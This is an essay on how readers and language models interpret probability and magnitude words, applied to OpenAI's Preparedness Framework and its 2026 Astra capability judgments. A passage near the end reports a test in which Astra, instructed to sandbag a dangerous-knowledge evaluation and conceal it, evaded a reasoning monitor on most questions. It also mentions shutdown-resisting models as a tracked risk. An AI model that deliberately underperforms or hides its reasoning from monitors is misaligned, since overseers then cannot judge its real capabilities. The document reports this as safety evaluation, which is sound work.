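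The table had very little effect on how people read the words. Only 6% of the people who had it gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of the control group. For "very unlikely", 52% of people with the table gave a range completely outside the official one. People's readings were closer to the panel's meaning when the words and numbers appeared together.

People read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Random error could explain some of this, because a reader can overshoot 95% by at most five points but can undershoot it by far more, so a few very low answers would lower the average. But it can't explain all of it, because most people in a later international study put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

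For that study, published in 2014, Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, surveyed 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a summary he wrote for the panel, puts the total at almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readings were closer to 50% than the authors had intended. These are the shares of estimates that matched the panel's scale:

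| Term | Official meaning | Separate table | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

The numbers helped most with the extreme terms, where they roughly doubled the share of correct readings. They also made the readings more similar across languages. Wintle and colleagues note that people given the separate table clicked on it only about one time in eight.

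Even with numbers in the sentence, most estimates were wrong by the panel's standard, while 82% of best estimates in Wintle and colleagues' brackets group were right. The design of the panel's scale may explain some of the difference. "Likely" officially covers everything above 66%, including chances that also count as "very likely", so a reader could reasonably assume that it stops at 90%, or not know where it stops. ICD 203 prints both ends of each range. People's opinions about climate change may also affect how they read a forecast about it.

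The wording of some test sentences probably made agreement worse. The researchers rewrote four sentences for the 2009 experiment to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely". One became a statement that it was unlikely that future cyclones would not become more intense, which is hard to follow. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say “Not”*, reanalysed the data and found that negative wording made people's judgments worse. But awkward sentences can't be the only cause, because Wintle and colleagues used different sentences and also found the poorest agreement for "unlikely".

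### Words, numbers or both

If numbers beside a word help so much, the word may not be needed. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with NATO's scale and 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada. Participants saw the scale, then read one forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. It gave the chance either that half would survive or that half would die, using a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), a numerical range (60–90% or 10–40%), or both. Participants could go back to the scale just before answering, but not while answering.

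Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those who got only the word gave a best estimate inside the official range. The figure was 69% both for those who got the word and the number and for those who got only the number, so adding the word to the number made no measurable difference.

People who got only words gave a median answer of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had seen the scale moments earlier. This was partly because 37% of them answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who got words and numbers and 6% of those who got only numbers. Many of them may have meant "I don't know". The scenario may also have encouraged the answer, since the forecast concerned *half* of the civilians, and in the words-only version that was the closest thing to a percentage. When Mandel and Irwin excluded these people, the medians moved into the correct ranges,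 but the words-only group still agreed less with the scale than the other groups did.

About half of the participants went back to the scale before answering. In the words-only group, the answers of those who did agreed with the scale more than the answers of those who didn't, but still less than those of people who had numbers in the forecast. So readers can interpret the words differently from the scale even when they have just looked at it.

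Mandel and Irwin also gave some of the words-only group a version of the scale that listed NATO's terms in order without numbers. Adding the numbers made no clear difference to participants' best estimates, but it raised the overlap between their ranges and NATO's from 33% to 40%, which is still low.

### The trouble with brackets

Bracketed numbers can create a new misunderstanding. In their reanalysis, Mandel and Irwin imagine an analyst who writes that an attack next week is "likely [55%-80%]". The range defines the word, but a reader could easily take it as the analyst's estimate for this particular attack. The analyst might think the chance is between 75% and 85%. No ICD 203 term covers that range, so the analyst has to choose between "likely" and "very likely", and either way the reader sees the wrong numbers.

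Budescu recommends keeping the words and always printing a range beside them, but letting writers narrow the range when they have good enough evidence, as in "likely (65–75%)". This would tell readers more, but it doesn't help when an estimate crosses the boundary between two terms. Mandel and Irwin would rather drop the words and print the analyst's own range or a single figure. They cite a study of information about a cancer medicine, in which people overestimated the risk more when they read "common" beside "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw only the number. Numbers alone seem to help readers understand the probability at least as well as the combination does, and they are less ambiguous.

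Organisations may still find the combination of words and numbers easier to accept. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes promoted it in a Canadian intelligence unit, where analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues recount that staff resisted at first because they thought numbers, especially percentages, would look scientifically calculated. Barnes reported that staff got used to it and that people paid more attention to the judgments.

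### Scales built from readers' own usage

Another approach is to change the scale to fit its readers. Ho and colleagues built two new scales from American participants' own readings of the four climate terms, one using best estimates and the other using membership functions. In both, they placed the boundaries where neighbouring terms were equally popular. They then checked the new scales against the answers of British and Australian participants. Between 40% and 50% of those answers fell inside the new ranges, depending on the method and the country. About 26% matched the panel's scale, although the participants had been able to look at it.

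Some of this improvement is almost automatic. "Very likely" covers ten points on the panel's scale and 25 on the new one built from membership functions, so an answer is much more likely to fall inside it. On the new scale, "likely" also runs from 40% to 75%, so a scientist could call an event likely while believing that it probably wouldn't happen. This may be because only four terms had to cover the whole scale, with none for an even chance. But it suggests that an agency shouldn't simply adopt whatever boundaries its readers produce.

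Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts, using 34 Canadians to build the scale and 27 Britons to test it. The scale built from membership functions matched 79% of the British analysts' judgments on average, compared with 53% for the American official scale and 56% for the one used by Britain's Defence Intelligence at the time. For most terms, the British analysts' judgments were closer to the American scale than to their own.

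The words for small chances did badly. Canadian analysts' best-fitting probability for "remote chance" averaged 23%, slightly higher than for "very unlikely". The standard deviation was 31 points, so a few analysts must have given very high numbers, perhaps because they misunderstood the task. The result is still worrying for anyone who wants a phrase for a chance below 5%. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the most extreme ranges, such as 0–1%, though they add that this works only if readers recognise the words as extreme.

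### From forecasts to criteria

In every experiment that compared the two, a separate table of definitions changed how people read the words much less than numbers printed in the sentence did. An AI developer that defines "very unlikely" in an appendix should therefore not expect most readers of its safety framework to apply the definition.

The developer's own safety committee might do better. Most participants in the format experiments were members of the public or people at a university, who had little reason to memorise a scale they would use for a few minutes. A committee that applied the same criterion to every new model could learn what its words meant. The British analysts matched their own official scale poorly, which is a reason for doubt, but none of these studies tested a small group of specialists who used one document for years.

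The tasks were also easier than applying a criterion. Participants read isolated sentences and said what probability the author had in mind. A committee has to estimate the probability itself and then decide whether the word fits. Suppose a criterion allows release if a catastrophe is "very unlikely [5–20%]", and two members read the brackets correctly. If one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 30%, they will still vote differently. The numbers would at least make it obvious that they disagree about how risky the model is, not about what "very unlikely" means.

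The format experiments also covered only probability words. A developer could print a number beside "plausible", as in "plausible [above 1%]", but this would turn a possibility word into a probability word and change what the criterion requires. A percentage alone wouldn't be enough for "significantly", because readers would still need a baseline.

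## How stakes, wording and reader change the number behind a word

In the 1980s, the US National Weather Service gave its forecasters a fixed vocabulary for rain. They had to describe a probability of 10% or 20% as a "slight chance", 30% to 50% as a "chance", and 60% or 70% as "likely". A safety committee that has worked with one document for years is more like these forecasters than like most experimental subjects.

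Weather forecasters' training didn't carry over to other subjects. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, gave professional forecasters statements about medicine. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, report some of the numbers. On average, the forecasters took a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained, not broken, to mean 39%, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%. The first number fits the Weather Service's definition of "chance", but the second fits its definition of "slight chance".

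### Rare events

The forecasters were probably influenced by the base rate, which is how often that kind of event happens. Sprained ankles are common and severe reactions to flu shots are very rare. But those two events differ in many other ways, so Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox ran a second experiment. Students read pairs of similar forecasts about events that a separate group had judged to have different base rates. For example, students gave "probable" a higher number for snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October.

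The base rate strongly affected the meaning of neutral terms like "possible" and of high-probability terms, but it had much less effect on low-probability terms like "rarely". This is one reason for criteria to use "very unlikely" rather than "possible" or "plausible".

Students' answers looked like some kind of average of the word's usual meaning and the base rate. If *m* is the usual meaning, *b* the base rate and *w* the weight on the word, a simple version is:

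reading = *wm* + (1 − *w*)*b*

Suppose "possible" usually means 50% to someone who averages a word's usual meaning with the event's base rate. They would read it as 65% for an event with a base rate of 80%, and as 25% for an event with a base rate of one in a million. The adjustment is in the right direction, but 25% is still far too high for a one-in-a-million event. The forecasters' 18% for the flu shot is also far too high, since hardly anyone would accept a vaccine with that chance of a life-threatening reaction.

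AI catastrophes have no agreed base rate, so each committee member has to supply their own. Two members who disagree about how dangerous AI is in general could therefore interpret "possible" differently before they see any test results. Wallsten and Budescu mention two earlier studies, one of political forecasters and one of students, in which people disagreed more about the meaning of most expressions when they read them in a specific context than in isolation.

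### Severe outcomes

Readers also seem to give a word a higher number when the outcome is worse. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that participants gave higher numbers, on average, when medical forecasts were about more serious conditions. In one experiment, described by Patt and Schrag (2003) in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, a doctor used the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, and participants estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. Weber and Hilton suggested that severe outcomes draw people's attention to the higher probabilities a phrase might cover, which they called a "worry effect".

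The effect of severity is hard to isolate in data like this because serious illnesses also tend to be rarer than mild ones. Not every study has found the effect. Wallsten and Budescu cite one from 1991 in which cancer patients responded similarly to verbal descriptions of the risk of death and the risk of illness from a blood transfusion. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, reports that several experiments, including work by Harris and Corner from 2011, have found the effect while controlling for base rates.

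Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, offer a different explanation, that people think the speaker is being polite. They chose deafness and insomnia, which were about equally common in France. Their 810 participants imagined a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop each one soon, and rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best-fitting probability averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

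Participants then said whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or to break the news tactfully. For deafness, 60% chose tact, compared with 17% for insomnia. These are the average best-fitting probabilities for each group:

| Condition | Doctor was uncertain | Doctor was tactful | Share who chose tact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deafness | 55% | 74% | 60% |
| Insomnia | 57% | 71% | 17% |

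Within each column, the two conditions have similar numbers. Almost all of the overall difference comes from the share of people who thought the doctor was being tactful:

- Deafness: 0.60 × 74% + 0.40 × 55% ≈ 66%
- Insomnia: 0.17 × 71% + 0.83 × 57% ≈ 59%

The 295 people who thought the doctor was uncertain about both conditions gave almost identical answers for the two. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the politeness explanation. Participants answered the question about tact last, so some who had already given a high number may have chosen tact to explain it.

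If politeness is the main cause, severity may have little effect on how people read a published safety framework, since nobody is breaking bad news to them. Severity could matter more inside a company. Ulmer and colleagues cite research showing that people hedge more when they address someone of higher status and when they discuss serious consequences. An employee who tells an executive that a model is "possibly" too dangerous to release may be fairly sure that it is.

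### Events that are both rare and severe

For a rare catastrophe, the base rate should lower the number people attach to a word and the severity should raise it. These experiments don't establish which effect is larger. The flu-shot reaction was both rarer and more severe than the sprained ankle, and the forecasters gave it the lower number, so the base rate may have had the larger effect in that case. But a reaction in one patient is very different from an attack that kills thousands of people, so the result may not carry over.

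Reading a higher number into a likelihood word usually makes a forecast more alarming, but it can make a criterion harder to meet, because there the word sets a threshold. Suppose a company must add safeguards if a disaster is "likely", and its committee puts the chance at 70%. If the committee takes "likely" to mean at least 65%, as it normally does, it will add them. If the severity of the disaster leads it to take "likely" to mean at least 75%, it won't. A low base rate would lower the threshold, and might make the committee more willing to act. This is speculative, because participants in these experiments interpreted other people's statements and didn't have to decide whether a word fitted their own estimates.

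Numbers may not remove the effect of context entirely. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?* (Windschitl and Weber, 1999), people read numerical forecasts from experts and used scales without numbers to rate how certain the events felt. Their ratings changed with the context. Two committee members could therefore agree that a risk is 5% and still feel differently about how threatening it is.

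### "Can", "could" and "possible"

People rarely use probability words when they explain why something is risky. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his research, Teigen (2025) describes a study of how people explained the risks of activities such as mountain climbing and drinking alcohol. Their explanations always mentioned how bad the outcome would be, but fewer than 15% mentioned how probable or frequent it was. People said things like "you can fall and be killed".

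"Can" doesn't appear on most lists that translate words into numbers, so Teigen and his colleagues studied how people use it for outcomes that vary in size. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) told participants about products such as laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences. Participants wrote that the batteries *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5 hours. They used "can" for the top of the range with both good and bad outcomes, often with "up to".

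An outcome at the top of the range is usually improbable. But in another experiment, people who read a statement with "can" tended to think the outcome was probable. Teigen and Filkuková call this a communication paradox, because speakers use "can" for extreme and unlikely outcomes while listeners take it to describe much more ordinary ones.

This problem could easily arise in a safety report. If testers attack a simulated power grid 50 times with a model's help and shut it down once, they might write that the model "could shut down a regional power grid", meaning that this was the worst result they saw. An executive might take them to mean that an attempt would probably succeed. The testers would have told the truth, and the executive's reading would be a normal one.

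In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkuková and Teigen found that people thought harmful side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than intended benefits that "can" happen. If this applies to AI, readers may think "the model could help an attacker" describes a more likely event than "the filter could stop an attacker".

People use "possible" the way they use "can". Teigen told students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. He asked them to complete "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", and 80% wrote $1,000. When he asked them to complete "In this lottery, it is almost impossible to win...", they wrote $1,000 again.

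Teigen thinks this is a problem for organisations with fixed scales, because the scales only work for events that either happen or don't. When outcomes vary in size, people can use even "likely" for probabilities outside its official range. In another study, participants saw a probability distribution for the cost of a highway. The cost had a 16% chance of falling between $100 million and $110 million, in the middle of the distribution, and 79% of people called that outcome likely. Few said the same of the highest or lowest costs, which also had a 16% chance, so people seem to have used "likely" to mean typical.

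The harm from an AI model also varies in size, so a statement about the "likely" number of deaths could mislead in the same way. Writers can avoid this by choosing a cut-off, such as "more than 1,000 people will die". That statement will turn out to be either true or false, so a fixed scale can apply to it.

### Phrases that point in different directions

Two phrases can convey about the same probability and still affect people differently. "A small chance" draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, while "unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it won't. Psychologists call this directionality, and they test for it by asking people to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because...". People usually complete this one with a reason why there won't be a flood.

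*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, that compared phrases like these. In the first, 301 people in Britain did three tasks, each with one of four phrases, though not necessarily the same one each time. They put a number on the phrase, chose a reason to complete a sentence about flooding, and used the phrase to describe a rise in sea level after looking at a graph of projections.

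| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the event | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% |

The probabilities didn't differ significantly, but the other answers did. The last column is especially worrying for anyone who writes about rare disasters, because most people thought "unlikely" suited an outcome that none of the projections supported, yet put its probability at about 19% when asked for a number.

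Directionality can also change decisions. Teigen says that in his 1999 work with Wibecke Brun, people would try a treatment if there was "some possibility" that it would help, but not if its helpfulness was "somewhat uncertain". Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". But in one of the 2025 experiments, directionality made little difference to how concerned 802 people were about severe warming.

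Fixed scales and safety frameworks tend to use negative phrases such as "unlikely" for low probabilities. A company that accepts a risk because it is "very unlikely" might hesitate if it had to write "there is a very small chance of a catastrophe", even though the two phrases could have the same official range. People seem to read numbers more like positive phrases such as "a small chance". In the experiment on warming, 79% of people who read "a 10–33% probability" thought the statement drew attention to the event happening, compared with 75% for "a small probability" and 34% for "unlikely".

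Directionality also affects how people judge a forecast afterwards. Teigen described two economists to a group of people. One economist said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of the group thought the second economist had a higher probability in mind. He told another group that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them said the first economist had been more right. The economist whose phrase suggested the lower probability got the credit because the phrase pointed towards what happened. Outsiders who check a company's past risk judgments could make the same mistake if they go by the wording alone.

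### Language models as readers and writers

People interpret a phrase more loosely when someone else chose it, according to research that Wallsten and Budescu describe. The writer or the reader may now be a language model, and several recent studies have tested how models use these words.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models' answers put the expressions in the same order as people's did, and the numbers were almost the same for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the other expressions, the models' numbers were higher. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

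That gap may reflect how people answer as much as how models do. Petridis and colleagues note that people split into two camps on "possible", one answering near 0 and the other near 50. If about a quarter of people answered 0 and the rest answered 50, the average would be 37, though nobody would have given that answer. The models' answers may match those of the larger camp. The models' average is also almost identical to 50, the most common answer for "possibly" among the intelligence analysts in Wark's survey.

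Asking a model to explain its answers usually made them more consistent, but it increased the differences between models. For "possible", explanations made the answers of some of the more advanced models less consistent. Petridis and colleagues suggest that these models may have been switching between the word's meanings.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked it for a matching phrase, and later asked it to turn that phrase back into a number. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four of the smaller models were off by more than 25. Larger models therefore seem to use these words fairly consistently, even when a human reader would attach different numbers to them.

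*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models as writers of likelihood phrases. The models received sets of simulated probabilities for events such as floods, cancer and good restaurant recommendations, and had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Most consistently chose the same phrase when given the same input again. But many were poorly calibrated, which here means that they didn't reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities.

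GPT-5.4 was an exception, with perfect consistency and a score of 0.96 out of 1 for calibration on likelihood. Most of the others were small models, so the study's title probably gives too bleak a picture of the best ones. But even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 for describing how *uncertain* a prediction was, or 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty. The researchers found no systematic difference between high-stakes and low-stakes topics, so the models showed no clear severity effect.

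The two studies suggest opposite errors. Petridis and colleagues warn that if a model interprets "unlikely" as a higher probability than people do, people will underestimate the risk it describes. In Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' study, the models tended to choose phrases that overstated the probabilities they were given, though GPT-5.4's average error was close to zero. How a model interprets a word may therefore be a poor guide to how it uses the word in a report.

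Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated how much confidence each phrase deserved, based on how often a model's answers were right when it used the phrase. For GPT-4o answering science questions, the estimate for "very likely" was 0.36, whereas people usually interpret it as 0.85. Relying on the exact figure of 0.36 would be a poor idea.

The estimates for "can" and "reasonable to assume" were also exactly 0.355, and the estimate for "likely" was zero, which suggests that the model used some of these phrases too rarely for a good estimate. GPT-4o is also much older than the best models in the other two studies.

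In earlier work by Belem and others, described by Petridis and colleagues, models gave the same likelihood expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true than when it accompanied one they treated as false. This resembles the base-rate effect in people, but it was substantially larger. A model summarising a colleague's warning about an AI catastrophe might therefore make the catastrophe sound more or less probable, depending on what the model already treats as true about such catastrophes.

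None of these studies tested a model that was drafting a safety report or applying a developer's criteria. The closest is Petridis and colleagues' example of a safety system that reports a fault as "improbable" and leaves its operator more confident than the system's estimate justifies. A company that uses a model to draft risk assessments could reduce this problem by having the model give a number as well as a word. The company should also check whether the wording changes when it switches to a new model, because the same test results could go from "unlikely" to "possible" even if nobody's view of the risk has changed.

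Phrases that compare two risks, such as "more likely", may be harder still, but Petridis and colleagues leave them for future research.

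## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: "plausible", "meaningful" and "cannot rule out"

Unlike most people in these experiments, OpenAI has had to make real decisions with likelihood words, because some of its models have come close to its thresholds. The text in question is version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. (A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal requirements such as those in the AI Act.)

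Under version 2, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the lower one, "High", needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### "Plausible" and "plausible chance"

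OpenAI defines "plausible" only once, in its rules for choosing which abilities to track, where it means that someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm.

This definition doesn't fit "plausible chance", the phrase OpenAI uses to decide which new deployments its framework covers. If "plausible" only meant that a pathway existed, OpenAI would have to run its tests on almost every small update. It ordinarily asks for no extra safety measures when it compresses or adapts a model that was below High, so it doesn't intend to do that. "Plausible chance" must mean a chance big enough to be worth testing for, but OpenAI doesn't give even a rough figure. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

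"Plausible" also appears in the rules on safeguards. OpenAI lists the "plausible ways" in which a model could cause severe harm and picks safeguards for each. To call the safeguards sufficient, it has to show that they address "all plausible known vectors". A demanding reading of "plausible" reduces safety here, because no safeguard has to stop an attack that someone has dismissed as implausible.

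OpenAI seems to have excluded few, if any, risks for being implausible. In Version 2, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier of research topics, partly because fissile material is hard to get and partly because OpenAI can't fully study the risk without classified information. It moved models that copy themselves and resist shutdown to the same tier because its account of how they would cause harm wasn't mature enough. It dropped persuasion because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI didn't argue in any of these cases that no causal pathway existed. The "plausible" criterion is therefore poor at excluding risks in practice as well as in theory, and most exclusions depend on the other criteria.

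### "Meaningful", "significantly" and "sufficiently minimize"

The thresholds themselves depend mostly on magnitude words, and OpenAI specifies some of what a judge would need to apply them.

| Wording | Where it applies | What OpenAI specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Significantly increase existing risk vectors" | High, all categories | The route to harm already exists | How large the increase must be |
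| "Meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector" | Critical, all categories | The route to harm has no ready precedent | How probable the harm must be |
| "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | High, biology and chemistry | The user is a novice with basic technical training, and the baseline is the tools of 2021 | How much help, and to how many novices |
| "Sufficiently minimize" | Safeguards at both levels | The kinds of argument OpenAI may use | How much risk may remain |

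"Meaningful" describes the size of a contribution in "meaningful assistance" and a level of risk in "meaningful risk". In the second phrase it works more like a probability word, but with no range attached. One reader could apply it to a 1% chance of a new kind of pandemic, while another could require at least 20%.

The fixed baseline is the best part of this wording. OpenAI compares each model's help to novices with what they could do using the tools of 2021, which guards against the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum. The baseline for safeguards can move, however, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and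 doesn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. A rival's release can therefore reduce the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model, even though it can't stop that model from counting as High in biology.

Even with a baseline, judges could disagree about the biology threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out that the wording could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or one that enables all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed with the first model and all 10,000 with the second. Trials of how much models help novices can narrow down the percentage, but someone still has to decide what percentage counts as meaningful.

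OpenAI can be more exact when it has something to measure. One of its two tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and can sustain this for several months. Two judges with the same records should usually agree on whether a model meets this test. But the test measures an ability, so it doesn't indicate how probable a catastrophe would be.

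"Sufficiently minimize" is the vaguest of these phrases and probably the most important, since it is the condition for release. The critique argues that the phrase is almost uninformative, because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous model. That seems correct. OpenAI lists arguments that could support a claim to have met the standard, for example that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitors catch people who get around the refusals, or that only trustworthy people have access. These examples aren't meant as a definitive checklist. Staff are supposed to set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work, so more exact standards may exist inside the company, but the framework doesn't contain them.

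### Who applies the words

The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group's question as whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". That phrase expresses a standard of conduct, and it describes the judgment more frankly than "sufficiently minimize" does.

OpenAI's leadership (the CEO or someone the CEO designates) makes the final decision. According to OpenAI, leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board of directors can reverse the decision. The people who judge whether the remaining risk is small enough therefore report to the people responsible for releasing products. The critique of version 2 advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants.

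None of these people has to follow the test scores. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold, but the verdict also reflects "holistic judgment". That is defensible because a test can be faulty, but it also means that whether two committees agreed would depend heavily on who sat on them.

### Treating a model as High without proof

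In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. That year it chose to treat a model as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can then find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. The framework doesn't mention treating a model as if it had crossed while the question is still open. OpenAI added that option in practice. It changes the test from "the model can provide meaningful assistance" to something closer to "we aren't confident that it can't", which is much easier to meet and so makes the trigger more cautious.

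OpenAI still does this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the Astra model in September 2026, gives the evidence in more detail. Four tests bear on the High threshold in biology. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a cautious score that counted every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
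|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published lab protocols with errors | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished lab protocols with errors | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its raw scores and three on the cautious scores. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and added that laboratory studies with novices might change this conclusion. It didn't say how many thresholds a model has to pass, so a different committee could have required all four. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI writes without qualification that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, and someone who read only that sentence would think the company had established this.

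OpenAI also concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, a threshold that concerns help for experts who want to create new threats. Astra fell short on all four tests OpenAI used for this threshold. It came closest on a test of predicting how well modified viruses would package their genetic material, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI regards all such tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it treated scores below the indicative thresholds as enough to rule out Critical. So it doesn't take "cannot rule out" literally, and the phrase can still exclude some models.

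This power depends on rough thresholds. For three of the four tests, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also depends on the model trying its best. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading its written reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it had apparently failed on purpose. OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed on the biology tests, though this result isn't evidence that Astra did so, because here it was following instructions.

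### Astra from 7 August to 3 September 2026

OpenAI first had to use its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model is Critical in this category if it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

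OpenAI announced its first finding on 7 August, the day after reaching it. It then published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August and *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

| Date | OpenAI's wording | Evidence it cited | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | A few days of internal tests, plus expert assessments, with no scores | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls, monitored Astra wherever it acted as an agent, and expanded safeguard testing |
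| 18 August | "May meet" the threshold | "Preliminary evidence", with no new results | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and many Astra workloads paused, and reported a two-week pause in some other training |
| 1 September | "Now believe" it meets the threshold | Benchmark scores, newly discovered flaws, and working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release, having restarted the large training run on 28 August |

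OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI seems to have used "cannot rule out", "may" and "might" for the same judgment, so the move from the first phrase to the second probably wasn't a change of mind. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had determined on 7 August that Astra "may have" critical capabilities, and on 1 September it recalled an assessment that Astra "might reach" that level. American intelligence analysts in the 2000s were supposed to use "might" for odds they couldn't assess and "cannot rule out" for something unlikely. A reader who knew that convention would have concluded that OpenAI had become more worried by 18 August.

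Outsiders can't tell from these phrases whether OpenAI's staff put the chance at 5% or 80% on 7 August. Pausing work was very cautious if they put it at 5%, but if they put it at 80%, the company was understating something it already expected to confirm. A number would have let outsiders see how much the following three weeks of testing changed the company's view.

The evidence for the final verdict was much better. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two zero-days. Experts then gave Astra real software to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. It took 29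 hours to break into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

The evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on *fully* hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A committee that gave more weight to these results, or wanted more than a few successes before writing "many" systems, could have kept Astra at High, but OpenAI chose the stricter verdict. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the threshold to the public as covering "many well-protected systems" and leaves out the requirement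 that the attacks include flaws "of all severity levels". The omission may just be meant to simplify the threshold for general readers, but the threshold as described is easier to reach.

### The instruction to halt

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra development activities that fell short of its new controls. On 18 August, it reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, but that a significant number of workloads were still paused. The framework doesn't quite describe a slowdown, although Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this one.

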